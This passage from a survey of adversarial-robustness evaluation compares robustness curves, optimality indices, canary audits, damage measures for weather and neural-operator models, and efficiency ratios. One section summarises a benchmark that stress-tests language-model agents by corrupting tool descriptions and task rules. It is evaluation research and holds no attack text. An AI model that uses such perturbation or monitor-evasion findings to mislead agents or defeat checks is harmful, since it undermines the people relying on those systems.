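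| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The best score on the first track was 66.56% in 2021 and rose by almost nine points over the next three years. None of these tracks uses L0 or L1.

### When robustness curves cross

The last two columns of the table imply that some rankings depend on the budget. On the first track, the best ordinary model beats the leading robust model by 5.9 points at a budget of zero. At 8/255, an undefended model typically gets almost nothing right, so the order must reverse between those two budgets.

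A robustness curve shows where this happens. Its height ρ(ε) is the robust accuracy at budget ε. In practice this is the share of images with d(x) > ε, where d(x) is the size of the smallest harmful perturbation an attack found for image x.

Take two models tested on the same five images, with these values of d:

- Model A: 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8
- Model B: 0, 0.3, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5

At a budget of 0.5, model A's robust accuracy is 100% and model B's is 60%. At 0.75, model A's falls to 20% while model B's stays at 60%. The ranking reverses because model A resists small perturbations on all five images, whereas model B is vulnerable to them on two images but withstands larger ones on the other three.

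In *Adversarial Frontiers*, published in July 2026, Scionis and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. At the customary L2 budget of 0.5, their CIFAR-10 model C19 has a robust accuracy of 70.3% and C9 58.9%, but C9 has the higher robust accuracy at larger budgets. C19's training used L-infinity attacks, while C9's combined L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks.

### Measuring whole curves

Scionis and colleagues measured curves for all 30 models under L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity, with 1,000 images for each model and norm. They used minimum-norm attacks because one run gives a value of d for every image and therefore a complete curve, whereas AutoAttack has to run again at every budget.

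Their pool contains seven attacks. PDPGD and FMN work under all four norms, ALMA under L1 and L2, PDGD and DDN only under L2, and σ-zero only under L0. APGD-min, their own minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD, works under every norm except L0. All seven can target each of the nine most likely wrong classes, and most can also restart from five random points. The attack frontier is the curve built from the smallest harmful perturbation that any run found for each image.

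The Attack Optimality Index (AOI), which Cinà and colleagues introduced in *AttackBench*, scores an attack by how close it comes to this frontier. Let R be the model's accuracy without perturbation multiplied by the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. This is the area that would remain under the curve if an attack never succeeded. Then

AOI = (R − area left by the attack) / (R − area left by the frontier)

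For example, if accuracy is 90% and the frontier reaches zero at a budget of 2, R is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If the area under the attack's curve is 0.72 and the area under the frontier is 0.60, the AOI is (1.8 − 0.72)/(1.8 − 0.60) = 1.08/1.20, or 90%.

One very resistant image can inflate this score. If one image in 1,000 moves the end of the frontier from 2 to 5, the two remaining areas barely change, but R rises to 4.5 and the same attack scores about 97%. A high AOI may therefore partly reflect a long range.

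Running the whole pool on every new model would take a lot of computation, so Scionis and colleagues look for a combination of attacks that needs less. They measure computation in queries, each of which is one forward or backward pass through the model, and allow at most 1,000 per run. Their greedy algorithm starts with no attacks. At each step it gives more queries to one attack, choosing the permitted increase that adds the most AOI per extra query, averaged over 17 of the models. They save the combinations it reaches at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. Under L1, the main run of FMN gets only 100 queries in all three, because more would rarely improve its result.

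Of the 13 models that the algorithm had not used, the largest combination matched or beat AutoAttack's AOI on all 13 under L1, 12 under L2 and 10 under L-infinity. This comparison somewhat favours the new method because the pool that supplies the combinations also defines the frontier, and because Scionis and colleagues had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curves by drawing straight lines between points at ten budgets.

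Robust accuracy at the customary budgets is a more direct comparison. The new combination lowered it by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack under L2 and 0.6 points more under L1. The largest difference under L2 was on ImageNet model I3, where robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new combination. Under L-infinity, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points. The leaderboard's fixed attacks therefore still work well at its chosen budget under L-infinity, the norm that most of the leaderboard uses.

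Comparing whole curves can also save work. More queries can only lower a model's measured curve, so a run with few queries is sometimes enough to reject a new model. After 4,000 queries, C9's L-infinity curve was already entirely below C6's curve after 12,000, so further attacks on C9 could not have put it ahead.

### How far do the rankings move?

Scionis and colleagues ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten budgets. As the budget varied, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking under L2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under L-infinity.

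To get one ranking without choosing a budget, they propose the Defense Optimality Index (DOI). It starts from an imaginary model that has, for each image, the largest d of any model in the pool. The curve of this imaginary model is the defence frontier, and

DOI = area under the model's curve / area under the defence frontier

DOI can rank models very differently from robust accuracy at one budget. C8 ranks 14th of 20 by robust accuracy at the usual L2 budget but third by DOI. On ImageNet, I3 has the highest robust accuracy (54.1%) at an L-infinity budget of 4/255 but ranks fourth by DOI.

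Some changes in rank reflect small differences in robustness. C6 is first by DOI under L-infinity and third at 8/255, where it trails the leader by 1.2 points, or 12 images out of 1,000. In the L2 ranking by DOI, only 5.3 points separate eighth place from 16th, so a model could move several places with little change in its robustness.

The choice of norm often matters more than the choice of budget. The table gives the DOI ranks of five CIFAR-10 models.

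| Model | Norm of the attacks used in training | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | L-infinity | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C8 | L1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C9 | L1, L2 and L-infinity | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| C11 | L2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C16 | L0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The difference between first and 14th place under L1 is large, with a DOI of 25.5% for C6 and 81.9% for C8. C16 ranks first under L0 but classifies no image correctly under attack at 8/255 in L-infinity. Even C9, which was trained against three norms at once, ranks only 15th under L-infinity.

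The ImageNet rankings agree better across norms than the CIFAR-10 rankings do. I4, I9 and I10, which come from the same paper, are in the top four under every norm, so using a single norm to find good models would be much less misleading for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10.

### What does the area hide?

The area under a robustness curve is the average of d(x), the size of the smallest harmful perturbation for each image x. In a test on n images, an image with d(x) = 0.7 adds 1/n to the curve's height from 0 to 0.7 and nothing after that, so it adds 0.7/n to the area. Adding up these contributions from all n images gives the average. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023) list this average among the original definitions of adversarial robustness.

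The DOI therefore ranks models by their average d(x). Adding a model to the pool can change every score but cannot reorder the existing models, because they all share the same denominator. In the five-image example, the defence frontier has an average d of 0.96, which gives model A a DOI of 71% and model B 81%. Adding a third model with d = 2 on every image would reduce these scores to 34% and 39%. A DOI of 80% can therefore be interpreted only relative to the pool and norm used to compute it.

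The range matters more because it can change how the models rank. The table compares models A and B by several summaries of the same two curves.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 0.5 | 100% | 60% |
| Robust accuracy at 0.75 | 20% | 60% |
| Area up to a budget of 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Area under the whole curve | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Area while accuracy is at least 50% | 0.66 | 0.60 |
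| Largest budget before accuracy drops below 50% | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Model B has the larger total area because three of its images withstand large perturbations. If an attacker could never exceed 0.8, this extra resistance would be useless. Scionis and colleagues integrate until the defence frontier reaches zero, which may include perturbations large enough to change what a person sees in the image, and resistance to those is not clearly desirable. They also acknowledge that users cannot tell from the area whether a model is stronger at small or large budgets, and advise them to consider which part of the curve matters to them.

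The plain area also gives every budget equal weight, although an auditor might weight budgets by how likely an attack of that size is to escape detection.

Earlier summaries tried to count only useful performance. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, argue that differences in accuracy are irrelevant once a system has become too inaccurate to use. Their example is a program that sorts mail by reading handwriting. If it misreads more than 5% of addresses, correcting its mistakes costs more than the program saves. They therefore set an acceptable accuracy τ and stop the integral where the curve drops below it:

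expected viable performance = ∫ ρ(ε) dε, from 0 to the budget at which ρ first falls below τ

The fifth row of the table uses this measure with τ = 50%, and model A ranks higher. With τ = 30%, model A stays at 0.66 but model B rises to 0.72 and ranks higher. An older tool, ROBY, reports the share of a chosen perturbation range over which accuracy stays acceptable. The last row shows that model B ranks higher on ROBY at the same 50% threshold, because its accuracy stays above the threshold over more of the range.

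McCoppin and colleagues saw the same dependence in four CIFAR-10 classifiers. With an accuracy threshold above about 95%, an ordinary classifier did best. Between 85% and 95%, a model trained against L2 perturbations of up to 0.25 did best, and at lower thresholds, models trained against larger perturbations did. The choice of threshold therefore needs a justification. Their suggested default depends only on the number of classes and is 25% for ten classes and 1.7% for 1,000. Few people would call an ImageNet classifier usable at an accuracy of 1.7%, so this default is a poor guide to what a user needs.

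### Average and weakest inputs

All these summaries average over images, so they can hide a small group on which the model fails very easily. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* proposes a way to look for such weak points and to report both their severity (how small a perturbation causes a failure) and coverage (how many test cases fail). The paper separates the two measures because one audit may find a few failures at tiny perturbations while another finds many at larger ones. A secondary requirement is that the audit use few resources.

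The method borrows from audits of privacy in machine learning, where researchers plant unusual examples, called canaries, in the training data and check how the model treats them. For a robustness audit, the steps are:

1. Train a reference model. For each training image, compute the margin m, the correct class's lead over the runner-up.
2. Estimate how small an attack could make that lead. For an L-infinity budget of ε, the estimate is m − ε‖∇m‖₁, which follows from the dual-norm rule. Pick the images with the lowest estimates.
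3. Replace their labels with the runner-up class. A cat that the reference model nearly mistook for a dog becomes a "dog".
4. Train the defended model on the altered data.
5. For each canary that the model has learned to call by its new label, search for a perturbation within the budget that restores the original label.

The main experiment used 500 canaries, which were CIFAR-10 training images (1% of the total) with replaced labels. It tested the original adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues and two later variants, MART and TRADES. All figures in the table are for an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

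| Training method | Robust accuracy | Attack success on ordinary test images | Canaries that learned the new label | Of those, original label restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 51.3% | 36.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% |
| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% |

The three models have similar robust accuracy, but the share of canaries that revert differs by up to 27 percentage points. Severity is also high. With Mądry's method, a budget of 4/255 was enough to restore 61% of the learned canaries. When the auditors moved the TRADES canaries closer to the model's decision boundary and retrained the model twice, the share restored rose from 64% to 74%.

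However, the 91.1% and 36.8% figures are not directly comparable. The ordinary attack makes the model misclassify an image it had classified correctly. The canary test starts from an image that the model has learned to mislabel and pushes the model back towards the correct answer. These images also come from the part of the training set where a change of class should be easiest.

A control experiment in the paper's appendix supports this caution. For each canary under Mądry's method, the auditors found an unaltered training image of the same class with a similar estimated margin. The trained model gave the runner-up label to 23.8% of these controls. Of these, 99.2% reverted to the correct label within 8/255, at an average perturbation of 2.82/255, compared with 3.87/255 for the canaries. Relabelling therefore gave the auditors more cases to test because it made the model mislabel more images,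 but it did not make those images easier to restore.

Coverage can also be poor when the attack's success rate is high. On ImageNet, the TRADES model learned only 2.4% of the new labels. The attack restored the original label in 96% of those cases, which is about 2% of all the canaries planted.

The audit also tested two defences that come with guarantees. With randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an image and takes a vote over the model's answers, the average guaranteed L2 radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. The attacks broke no guarantee, but a user who saw only the average radius over the whole test set would not have known that some inputs had so little protection.

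Planting canaries requires access to the training process. Anyone who has already run minimum-norm attacks can look for weak inputs with less work by sorting the images by d(x) and reporting the lowest values. In the five-image example, model A's weakest image has a d(x) of 0.6, while model B misclassifies one image with no perturbation and another at 0.3, even though model B has the larger average d(x). Grouping the images by class can show whether the weak ones have something in common. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied widely between classes, and that models trained against L-infinity attacks did especially badly on deer.

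## How is damage to the output measured?

Robust accuracy and attack success rate are based on whether each output is right or wrong, so mistaking a spaniel for a setter counts as much as mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign. This distinction makes little sense for many systems. A forecast of tomorrow's temperature is almost never exactly right, and a transcript of a long document nearly always contains a mistake. An auditor of such a system has to choose a reference output and measure how far the system's output is from it.

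### Formulas for four kinds of output

Most damage measures compare the output under perturbation, f(x + δ), with a reference output r. The formula depends on the kind of output.

- Class labels: the loss of accuracy is a₀ − a₁, where a₀ is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly without a perturbation and a₁ is the share with one.
- Predicted fields, such as the pressure at thousands of points: the relative L2 error is ‖f(x + δ) − r‖₂ / ‖r‖₂.
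- Text: the edit distance is the smallest number of edits that turns r into f(x + δ). Auditors often divide it by the length of r.
- Actions: the loss of task success is C − P, where C is the score on unperturbed tasks and P is the score on perturbed ones. The relative loss is 100 × (C − P)/C.

Relative L2 error combines the errors across the whole field into one number, so very different errors can give the same result. For a field with the value 1 at each of 10,000 points, the relative L2 error is 10% if one point is off by 10 and the rest are exact, but also if every point is off by 0.1. The largest single error is a hundred times greater in the first case, which matters to an engineer watching for hot spots.

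The result also depends on where the scale has its zero. A forecast of 22 °C instead of 20 °C is off by 10%, but in kelvin the same error is 0.7%.

Edit distance can also misrepresent how serious an error is. Misreading "100 euros" as "700 euros" counts as one edit, the same as omitting a comma. Moving a 200-character paragraph to the end of a page can count as 400 edits, although every word is still there.

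Averages are especially poor at showing damage to rare events. In *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025) try to alter the cyclone tracks that a detection program extracts from AI weather forecasts. Cyclones occupy less than 0.01% of the map's grid cells at any moment, so an attack that moved every cyclone to the wrong ocean would change less than 0.02% of the cells. The researchers instead measure how much of the attacker's chosen track appears in the output and how many false alarms come with it.

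### The choice of reference

The reference r can be the ground truth or the model's output without the perturbation (the clean output). Comparing with the ground truth measures the error a user would see, but part of that error was there before the attack. Comparing with the clean output isolates the effect of the perturbation and doesn't require knowing the ground truth.

For an accurate model the two give nearly the same figure. If c is the model's relative error without a perturbation and D is the damage relative to its clean output, then

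(1 − c)D − c ≤ relative error against the truth ≤ (1 + c)D + c

If the clean error c is 1.5% and the damage D is 30%, the perturbed prediction's error against the truth is between 28% and 32%. If c is 20%, the same damage could mean an error anywhere from 4% to 56%, so the perturbation may even have improved the prediction.

When the attacker wants a particular output, an auditor can also measure how far the model's output is from that target. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to make a 24-hour forecast from FourCastNet, an AI weather model, match the temperatures of a target set 120 hours ahead. Their maps show that the attacked forecast was closer to the target than to the true temperatures. They put no limit on the perturbation in that test, so it shows that the model can be steered but gives little indication of how easily.

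### Net change and paired counts

A drop in accuracy is a net figure, because inputs that the perturbation happens to correct cancel out inputs that it spoils. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, recommend comparing the two answers for each image. Let h be the share of images that go from correct to wrong, r the share that go from wrong to correct, and w the share that go from one wrong answer to another. Then

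loss of accuracy = h − r

label-change rate = h + r + w

Suppose that perturbing 1,000 images changes 60 answers from correct to wrong, 50 from wrong to correct and 30 from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy falls by one percentage point, but the model's answer changes on 14% of the images. The difference between these two measures matters most for random or fixed perturbations. An attack designed only to cause errors can skip images that are already misclassified, so it produces few corrections.

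Even these counts can miss damage when a system acts only on confident answers. Wei and colleagues give an example with two images of the same class, where the system accepts only answers with a probability of at least 0.8. Without perturbation, the model is correct on both images, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. With perturbation, it is correct on one with a probability of 0.6 and wrong on the other with a probability of 0.8, so the only answer the system accepts is wrong.

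If the 0.9 image fell to 0.6, the system no longer accepts a correct answer it used to accept. If the 0.9 image became wrong, the system now accepts an error where it used to accept a correct answer. In both cases, accuracy falls from 100% to 50% and one image goes from correct to wrong, so only a record that links the two results for each image can distinguish them.

Wei and colleagues also found that an auditor without those links can still calculate the tightest possible bounds on lost acceptances from both sets of predictions and the number of images in each class that stayed correct. Adding the other counts narrows only the bounds on accepted answers that became accepted errors, which it did in 195 of the 450 combinations of model and condition they examined.

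### Thresholds in an audit of a heat exchanger

An auditor can turn continuous damage into success or failure by setting a threshold. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, March 2026) shows how strongly the choice of threshold can affect a ranking. The study tested neural networks that imitate a slow physical simulation of a type of heat exchanger studied for advanced nuclear reactors.

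Roy and colleagues compared four network architectures whose errors on 310 unperturbed test cases were almost the same, between 1.28% and 1.52%. Each network receives 102 numbers: the speed and temperature of the fluid at the inlet, and the heat flow through the wall at 100 positions. It predicts the pressure and three velocity components at 3,977 points, or 15,908 values in all.

The attacker may replace 1, 3, 5 or 10 of the inputs with any value within one standard deviation of that input's average in the training data. Each false reading therefore looks ordinary but may be far from the real one. For example, an inlet temperature of 323 kelvin could become 275.

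Roy and colleagues searched for the most damaging replacement using differential evolution, which needs no gradients. The search keeps a population of candidates, each a list of positions and new values. For up to 150 rounds, it combines them into new candidates and keeps those that do more damage. Damage is the relative L2 error measured against the network's output on the clean input.

The table shows the percentage of test cases in which the damage exceeded each threshold. The four figures in each cell are for 1, 3, 5 and 10 changed inputs.

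| Network | Above 10% | Above 20% | Above 30% | Above 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 100 / 100 / 100 / 100 | 55.8 / 67.4 / 73.8 / 91.7 | 9.4 / 13.1 / 22.6 / 36.1 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 |
| NOMAD | 87.0 / 100 / 100 / 100 | 54.2 / 80.9 / 91.0 / 100 | 8.6 / 22.6 / 47.7 / 62.3 | 0 / 0 / 2.2 / 17.1 |
| S-DeepONet | 100 / 100 / 100 / 100 | 51.9 / 100 / 100 / 100 | 17.1 / 94.5 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 77.7 / 93.5 / 99.0 |
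| POD-DeepONet | 100 / 100 / 100 / 100 | 71.3 / 73.6 / 71.9 / 71.9 | 24.5 / 25.2 / 28.4 / 29.6 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 |

At the 30% threshold with one changed input, POD-DeepONet fails in 24.5% of cases and S-DeepONet in 17.1%. With three changed inputs, the rates are 25.2% for POD-DeepONet and 94.5% for S-DeepONet. At the 20% threshold, S-DeepONet goes from the lowest failure rate of the four networks to the highest. At the 10% threshold, the networks' failure rates barely differ.

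POD-DeepONet's rate at 20% falls slightly between three and five inputs, which can only mean that the search missed some successful perturbations.

Roy and colleagues explain the reversal by measuring how strongly the whole output responds to a small change in each input. Squaring the sum of these sensitivities and dividing by the sum of their squares gives an effective number of sensitive inputs, just as the effective support gives the number of elements that share a perturbation. This number is 1.02 for POD-DeepONet, 4.35 for S-DeepONet and about 32 for the other two models. POD-DeepONet depends almost entirely on one input, so an attacker who has changed that input gains little from changing nine more. S-DeepONet processes the 100 heat-flow values in sequence, so the last few strongly influence the output, and attacks on the model concentrate on those values.

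POD-DeepONet also builds its output from 32 fixed patterns for each variable. Roy and colleagues say this caps its error, but that can't be the full explanation, because a network can scale a fixed pattern to any size. The limited range of the one sensitive input would be enough to make the error plateau.

The control used 50 random perturbations on each test case, with the same number of changed inputs and the same range of values as the search. At the 30% threshold with three changed inputs, random perturbations had a 1.0% success rate against S-DeepONet, compared with 94.5% for the search. The search could try up to 18,000 candidates, so part of this gap may come from the number of attempts.

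The threshold also makes the random perturbations look less harmful than they were. None of the perturbations that changed three inputs pushed NOMAD above 30%, but their average damage was 12.0%. Reporting only the success rate of zero would hide this damage, which is many times larger than the network's stated clean error.

The attacks were also tested against a simple monitor that flags outputs more than three standard deviations from what is normal for unperturbed cases. The monitor missed every successful attack that changed a single input. It missed between 0% and 28% of those that changed three or more, depending on the network, and none for S-DeepONet.

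With such a monitor in place, S-DeepONet's high failure rate at three inputs would matter much less, and POD-DeepONet would again be the greater concern. The monitor would also catch the largest errors in the study, which reached 62.8%. Errors above 40% occurred only in S-DeepONet and NOMAD, and only under attacks on several inputs, which the monitor detects in both networks.

Attacks that changed one input produced pressure errors of 61% to 73%, but all pressures in the training data lie between 98,450 and 102,380 pascals. A prediction that was off by 70% in pascals would fall far outside that range, and the monitor would have flagged it. Roy and colleagues therefore probably computed these errors on outputs rescaled to run from −1 to 1, whereas they state the clean errors for unscaled predictions. If so, their comparison of a 1.5% clean error with 37–63% under attack mixes two scales. This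 would not change the rankings in the table.

Roy and colleagues' damage figures show how much damage a false reading does, but not how much of that damage comes from the network. The original simulation would also give a wrong result if it received a false inlet temperature, and Roy and colleagues prove that a network that imitates a system accurately must inherit its sensitivities. Measuring the network's share would require running the simulation on the perturbed inputs, which takes 45 to 90 minutes per case.

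### Weather forecasts and the reverse design

Raw damage in physical units is easier to interpret than a percentage. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, an AI weather model from Google. They chose 100 of the world's 1,000 largest population centres and a random date in 2022 for each. They then added small perturbations to the model's global weather input from two days before that date, to try to make it predict extreme wind, heat or rain.

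Imgrund and colleagues limit the standard deviation of the noise added to each variable to 0.25% of the background error, which is the usual gap between a short-range forecast and the weather state later estimated from observations. They consider this less than the influence of a single satellite. In their abstract, they describe changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, but the budget limits the size of the noise, not how many values it changes.

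At the maximum budget, the attack raised the predicted wind speed by an average of 30.7 metres per second, the temperature by 24.6 °C and the rainfall by 221 millimetres in 12 hours. We cannot tell from these figures which forecast is the most vulnerable, because they are in different units with no common scale.

The reverse design avoids this problem. It fixes the amount of damage, D₀, and looks for the smallest budget that causes it:

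required budget = smallest ‖δ‖ for which damage ≥ D₀

This is the minimum-norm problem with a damage threshold, D₀, in place of a wrong label. Imgrund and colleagues set D₀ separately for wind, temperature and rain, each time at a departure from the seasonal average large enough for meteorologists to call the weather extreme. Reaching D₀ took noise of about 0.08% for wind and temperature and less than 0.05% for rain. Rain forecasts are therefore the easiest of the three to push to an extreme, which readers could not tell from the raw figures.

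The required budget can also be used to estimate the chance of detection. Imgrund and colleagues assumed a defender who knows the normal noise level exactly and tests whether the data are noisier than usual. At the budgets their attack needed, this test would detect about 3% of the attacks on wind and temperature and 0.2% of those on rain. An older attack, AdvDM, needed so much more noise to reach the same thresholds that the test would detect it more than 99.9% of the time. The test is more powerful than any available in practice, so its low detection rates against their attack are strong evidence that statistical checks alone would not stop it.

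With this design, some attacks never reach the threshold within the tested range, so the auditor either has only a lower limit on the budget they need or must extrapolate, as Imgrund and colleagues did. The choice of D₀ also matters. In the heat-exchanger study, changing one input causes damage above 20% in at least half of the test cases for all four networks. At a threshold of 30%, S-DeepONet needs three changed inputs and NOMAD needs ten, while the other two do not reach it even with ten.

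An attacker does not always want greater damage. Imgrund and colleagues used their method to hide the European heat wave of 2006 from the forecast. The attack lowered the forecast too far, to 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea in midsummer. It would score higher on an absolute measure of damage than an attack that lowered the forecast to ordinary summer temperatures, but a meteorologist would be much more likely to question the result.

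### Lost task success in language-model agents

Language-model agents carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as file readers and calendars. Norms can't measure the size of a false sentence in a tool's instructions, so audits of agents usually report only how much task success drops.

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, October 2026) tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers professional work in banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon covers tasks across several software applications. A language model prepared 12 perturbed versions of each task. Each version removes something, adds something irrelevant or introduces an error in one of four sources of information: the user's request, the rules for the task, the context carried over from earlier, or the description of the tools. A second language model checked that each version kept the task's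 original goal and could still be solved.

| | Clean score | Perturbed score | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models, APEX-Agents | 70.3 | 55.0 | 15.3 | 21.8% |
| All ten models, Toolathlon | 25.0 | 18.4 | 6.6 | 26.4% |
| Kimi-K3, Toolathlon | 32.0 | 23.0 | 9.0 | 28.1% |
| Hunyuan-3-High, Toolathlon | 16.0 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 48.1% |

The perturbations took away more points on APEX-Agents but a larger share of the clean score, called relative loss, on Toolathlon. The two measures also rank some models differently. On Toolathlon, Kimi-K3 loses more points than Hunyuan-3-High but a much smaller share of its score. Xu and colleagues prefer relative loss for comparing models, because a model with a low clean score has few points to lose. They also use it to compare the two benchmarks, of which only APEX-Agents gives partial credit.

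Relative loss is unstable when the clean score is low. Hunyuan-3-High's clean score on Toolathlon was 16%, or four of 25 tasks, and each model attempted each version only once. If Hunyuan-3-High had solved one more clean task, its relative loss would have been 59% instead of 48%.

Xu and colleagues compared small edits with large ones without using a norm. Making a tool's description false lowered Hunyuan-3-High's success by 21.1 points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3. They suggest that the agent detects a missing tool, whereas a false description produces no error message. Each figure comes from only 19 cases, so the difference may be partly due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that larger edits do more harm.

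Task success also leaves out damage to the runs that succeed. Hunyuan-3-High used 73% more tokens on average in its successful runs under perturbation. The median hardly changed, so a few very long runs account for the increase. The score also counts all failures the same, although a user would notice an abandoned task much more easily than a confident wrong answer. Among 30 failures of another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent gave up in one and showed no sign of suspecting a mistake in 27.

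### Where absolute damage misleads

Absolute damage generally rises with the budget, so it means little unless the auditor also states the budget. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, studied networks that predict how parts of the human brain respond to a picture. They measured the largest absolute change from a network's clean prediction within an L2 budget. This change grew with the budget for every type of network. Ordinary networks were already highly sensitive at the smallest budget tested, while those trained on adversarial examples needed larger perturbations to shift as far. A damage figure at a budget of 5 therefore cannot be compared with another study's figure at a budget of 1.

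Output damage can stop rising as the perturbation grows. A model that solves 12% of its tasks can lose at most 12 percentage points, however strong the attack. POD-DeepONet's errors level off below 40%, so an audit that changes ten inputs measures almost the same damage as an audit that changes one, and its result doesn't show that the other nine changes added almost nothing. Near such a ceiling, two attacks can look equally strong even though one needed a much larger perturbation.

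Damage figures from different tasks seldom share a scale. McNeal and Ratan Murty warn that their measure has no upper limit and that readers should not use it to compare brain regions, even though the unit is the same. If a region's predicted responses normally vary widely, a large change can still be small relative to that variation. Dividing by the normal variation helps, as it does with sensor readings, but a different choice of what counts as normal may change how the regions rank.

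## What does damage per perturbed element show, and where does it mislead?

Large perturbations usually do more damage than small ones, so auditors often divide the damage by the size of the perturbation. This ratio, called efficiency, helps them find small parts of an input or a model that matter a great deal, but it is a poor guide to the total harm an attack can do.

### Four ratios

Let D(k) be the damage from changing k elements, D the damage from any one perturbation, and a its footprint. Four ratios are in use:

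- Average damage per element: D(k) / k
- Marginal damage of the next element: D(k + 1) − D(k)
- Damage per unit of footprint: D / a
- Local gain: ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖δ‖

Damage per perturbed element shows how much output damage an attacker causes, on average, with each change. If it is very high when the attacker changes only a few elements, the model has a few weak points worth protecting.

The marginal damage helps a defender decide when to stop adding protection. *SANAI* (2026), which proposes a way to correct errors in a model's stored weights, ranks the weights of an image classifier by how much damage an attack on each could do. Almost all of this estimated damage comes from the top 1% of weights. Protecting the layers that contain those weights, about a quarter of the model, kept accuracy at 95.0% when each bit had a 6% chance of being wrong. Extending the protection to the next 8%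 of weights doubled the overhead without improving accuracy. The simulated errors occurred only in protected layers, so the test does not show how much harm errors elsewhere would do.

Damage per unit of footprint can be used to compare perturbations of different shapes, such as a pen line and a coffee stain. Local gain measures how strongly a model amplifies a change, and it remains useful when a perturbation changes every element, which makes counting the changed elements pointless.

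The largest local gain between any two inputs in a region is the model's Lipschitz constant there, usually written L. It limits the damage:

damage ≤ L × ‖δ‖

Any gain an auditor measures is a lower bound on L. An upper bound for a neural network is the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants, but this can be far too high. For ten layers with a constant of 2 each, the upper bound is 1,024.

### Efficiency in the five-weight model

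The linear model with weights (8, 4, 2, 1, 1) shows how the ratios differ when the attacker again changes the k elements with the largest weights by 0.1 each.

| k | Total damage | Added by the last element | Average per element | Gain in L1 | Gain in L2 | Gain in L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 12 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 4.7 | 8.1 | 14 |
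| 4 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 3.8 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 16 |

The average damage per element is highest at k = 1, where the total damage is lowest, so ranking these five attacks by that average would put the weakest one first. The average falls whenever the next element adds less damage than the current average.

Damage per unit of footprint gives the same order. If each element is a fifth of the input, the ratio falls from 4.0 at k = 1 to 1.6 at k = 5.

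The ranking of the attacks by local gain depends on the norm. In L1, the gain is highest for the attack that changes one element, in L2 for the one that changes two, and in L-infinity for the one that changes all five. The model's Lipschitz constants in these norms are 8, 9.27 and 16, the dual norms of its weights. None of the five attacks reaches 9.27 in L2, because that requires changing each element in proportion to its weight.

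### When elements interact

In the five-weight model, the damage from two changes is the sum of the damage from each. In other systems, two elements i and j may interact:

interaction = D(i and j) − D(i) − D(j)

Suppose a controller uses the median of three thermometers that all read 20 °C. Raising any one reading to 30 °C leaves the median at 20 °C, so testing the thermometers one at a time would reveal no weakness. Raising two readings moves the median to 30 °C. The interaction, which is the joint damage minus the sum of the separate damages, is therefore 10 °C. The average damage per thermometer is 0, 5 and 3.3 °C for one, two and three false readings.

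Interactions can also be negative. If one pen line makes a document parser drop a row, a second line through the same row adds no further damage.

In the heat-exchanger study, S-DeepONet's attack success rate at the 30% error threshold is 17.1, 31.5, 20 and 10 percentage points per changed input for 1, 3, 5 and 10 inputs. The rise from one input to three suggests that the inputs reinforce each other, but a pass/fail threshold can produce the same pattern without any interaction. If one change causes an error of 20% and a second adds 15 points, the attack fails with the first change alone and succeeds with both, even though the errors only add.

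Roy and colleagues report attacks on S-DeepONet that change 1, 3, 5 or 10 inputs. Averaged over all their thresholds, the errors from successful attacks are about 26%, 42%, 52% and 50%, respectively. The error per changed input falls at each step, from 26 points to 14, 10 and 5. The peak in attack success at three inputs is therefore weak evidence that the inputs interact.

The formula for damage can also make damage per perturbed element fall as more elements are perturbed. If two changes each shift a different output by 1, the L2 error is 1 for either change alone but 1.41 for both together, or 0.71 per change.

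### Extreme efficiency: faults in stored weights

Some of the highest damage per perturbed element on record comes from changing the model instead of its input. A computer stores each of the model's weights as bits, and a memory fault, accidental or deliberate, can flip a bit between 0 and 1. The perturbed element is then a single bit.

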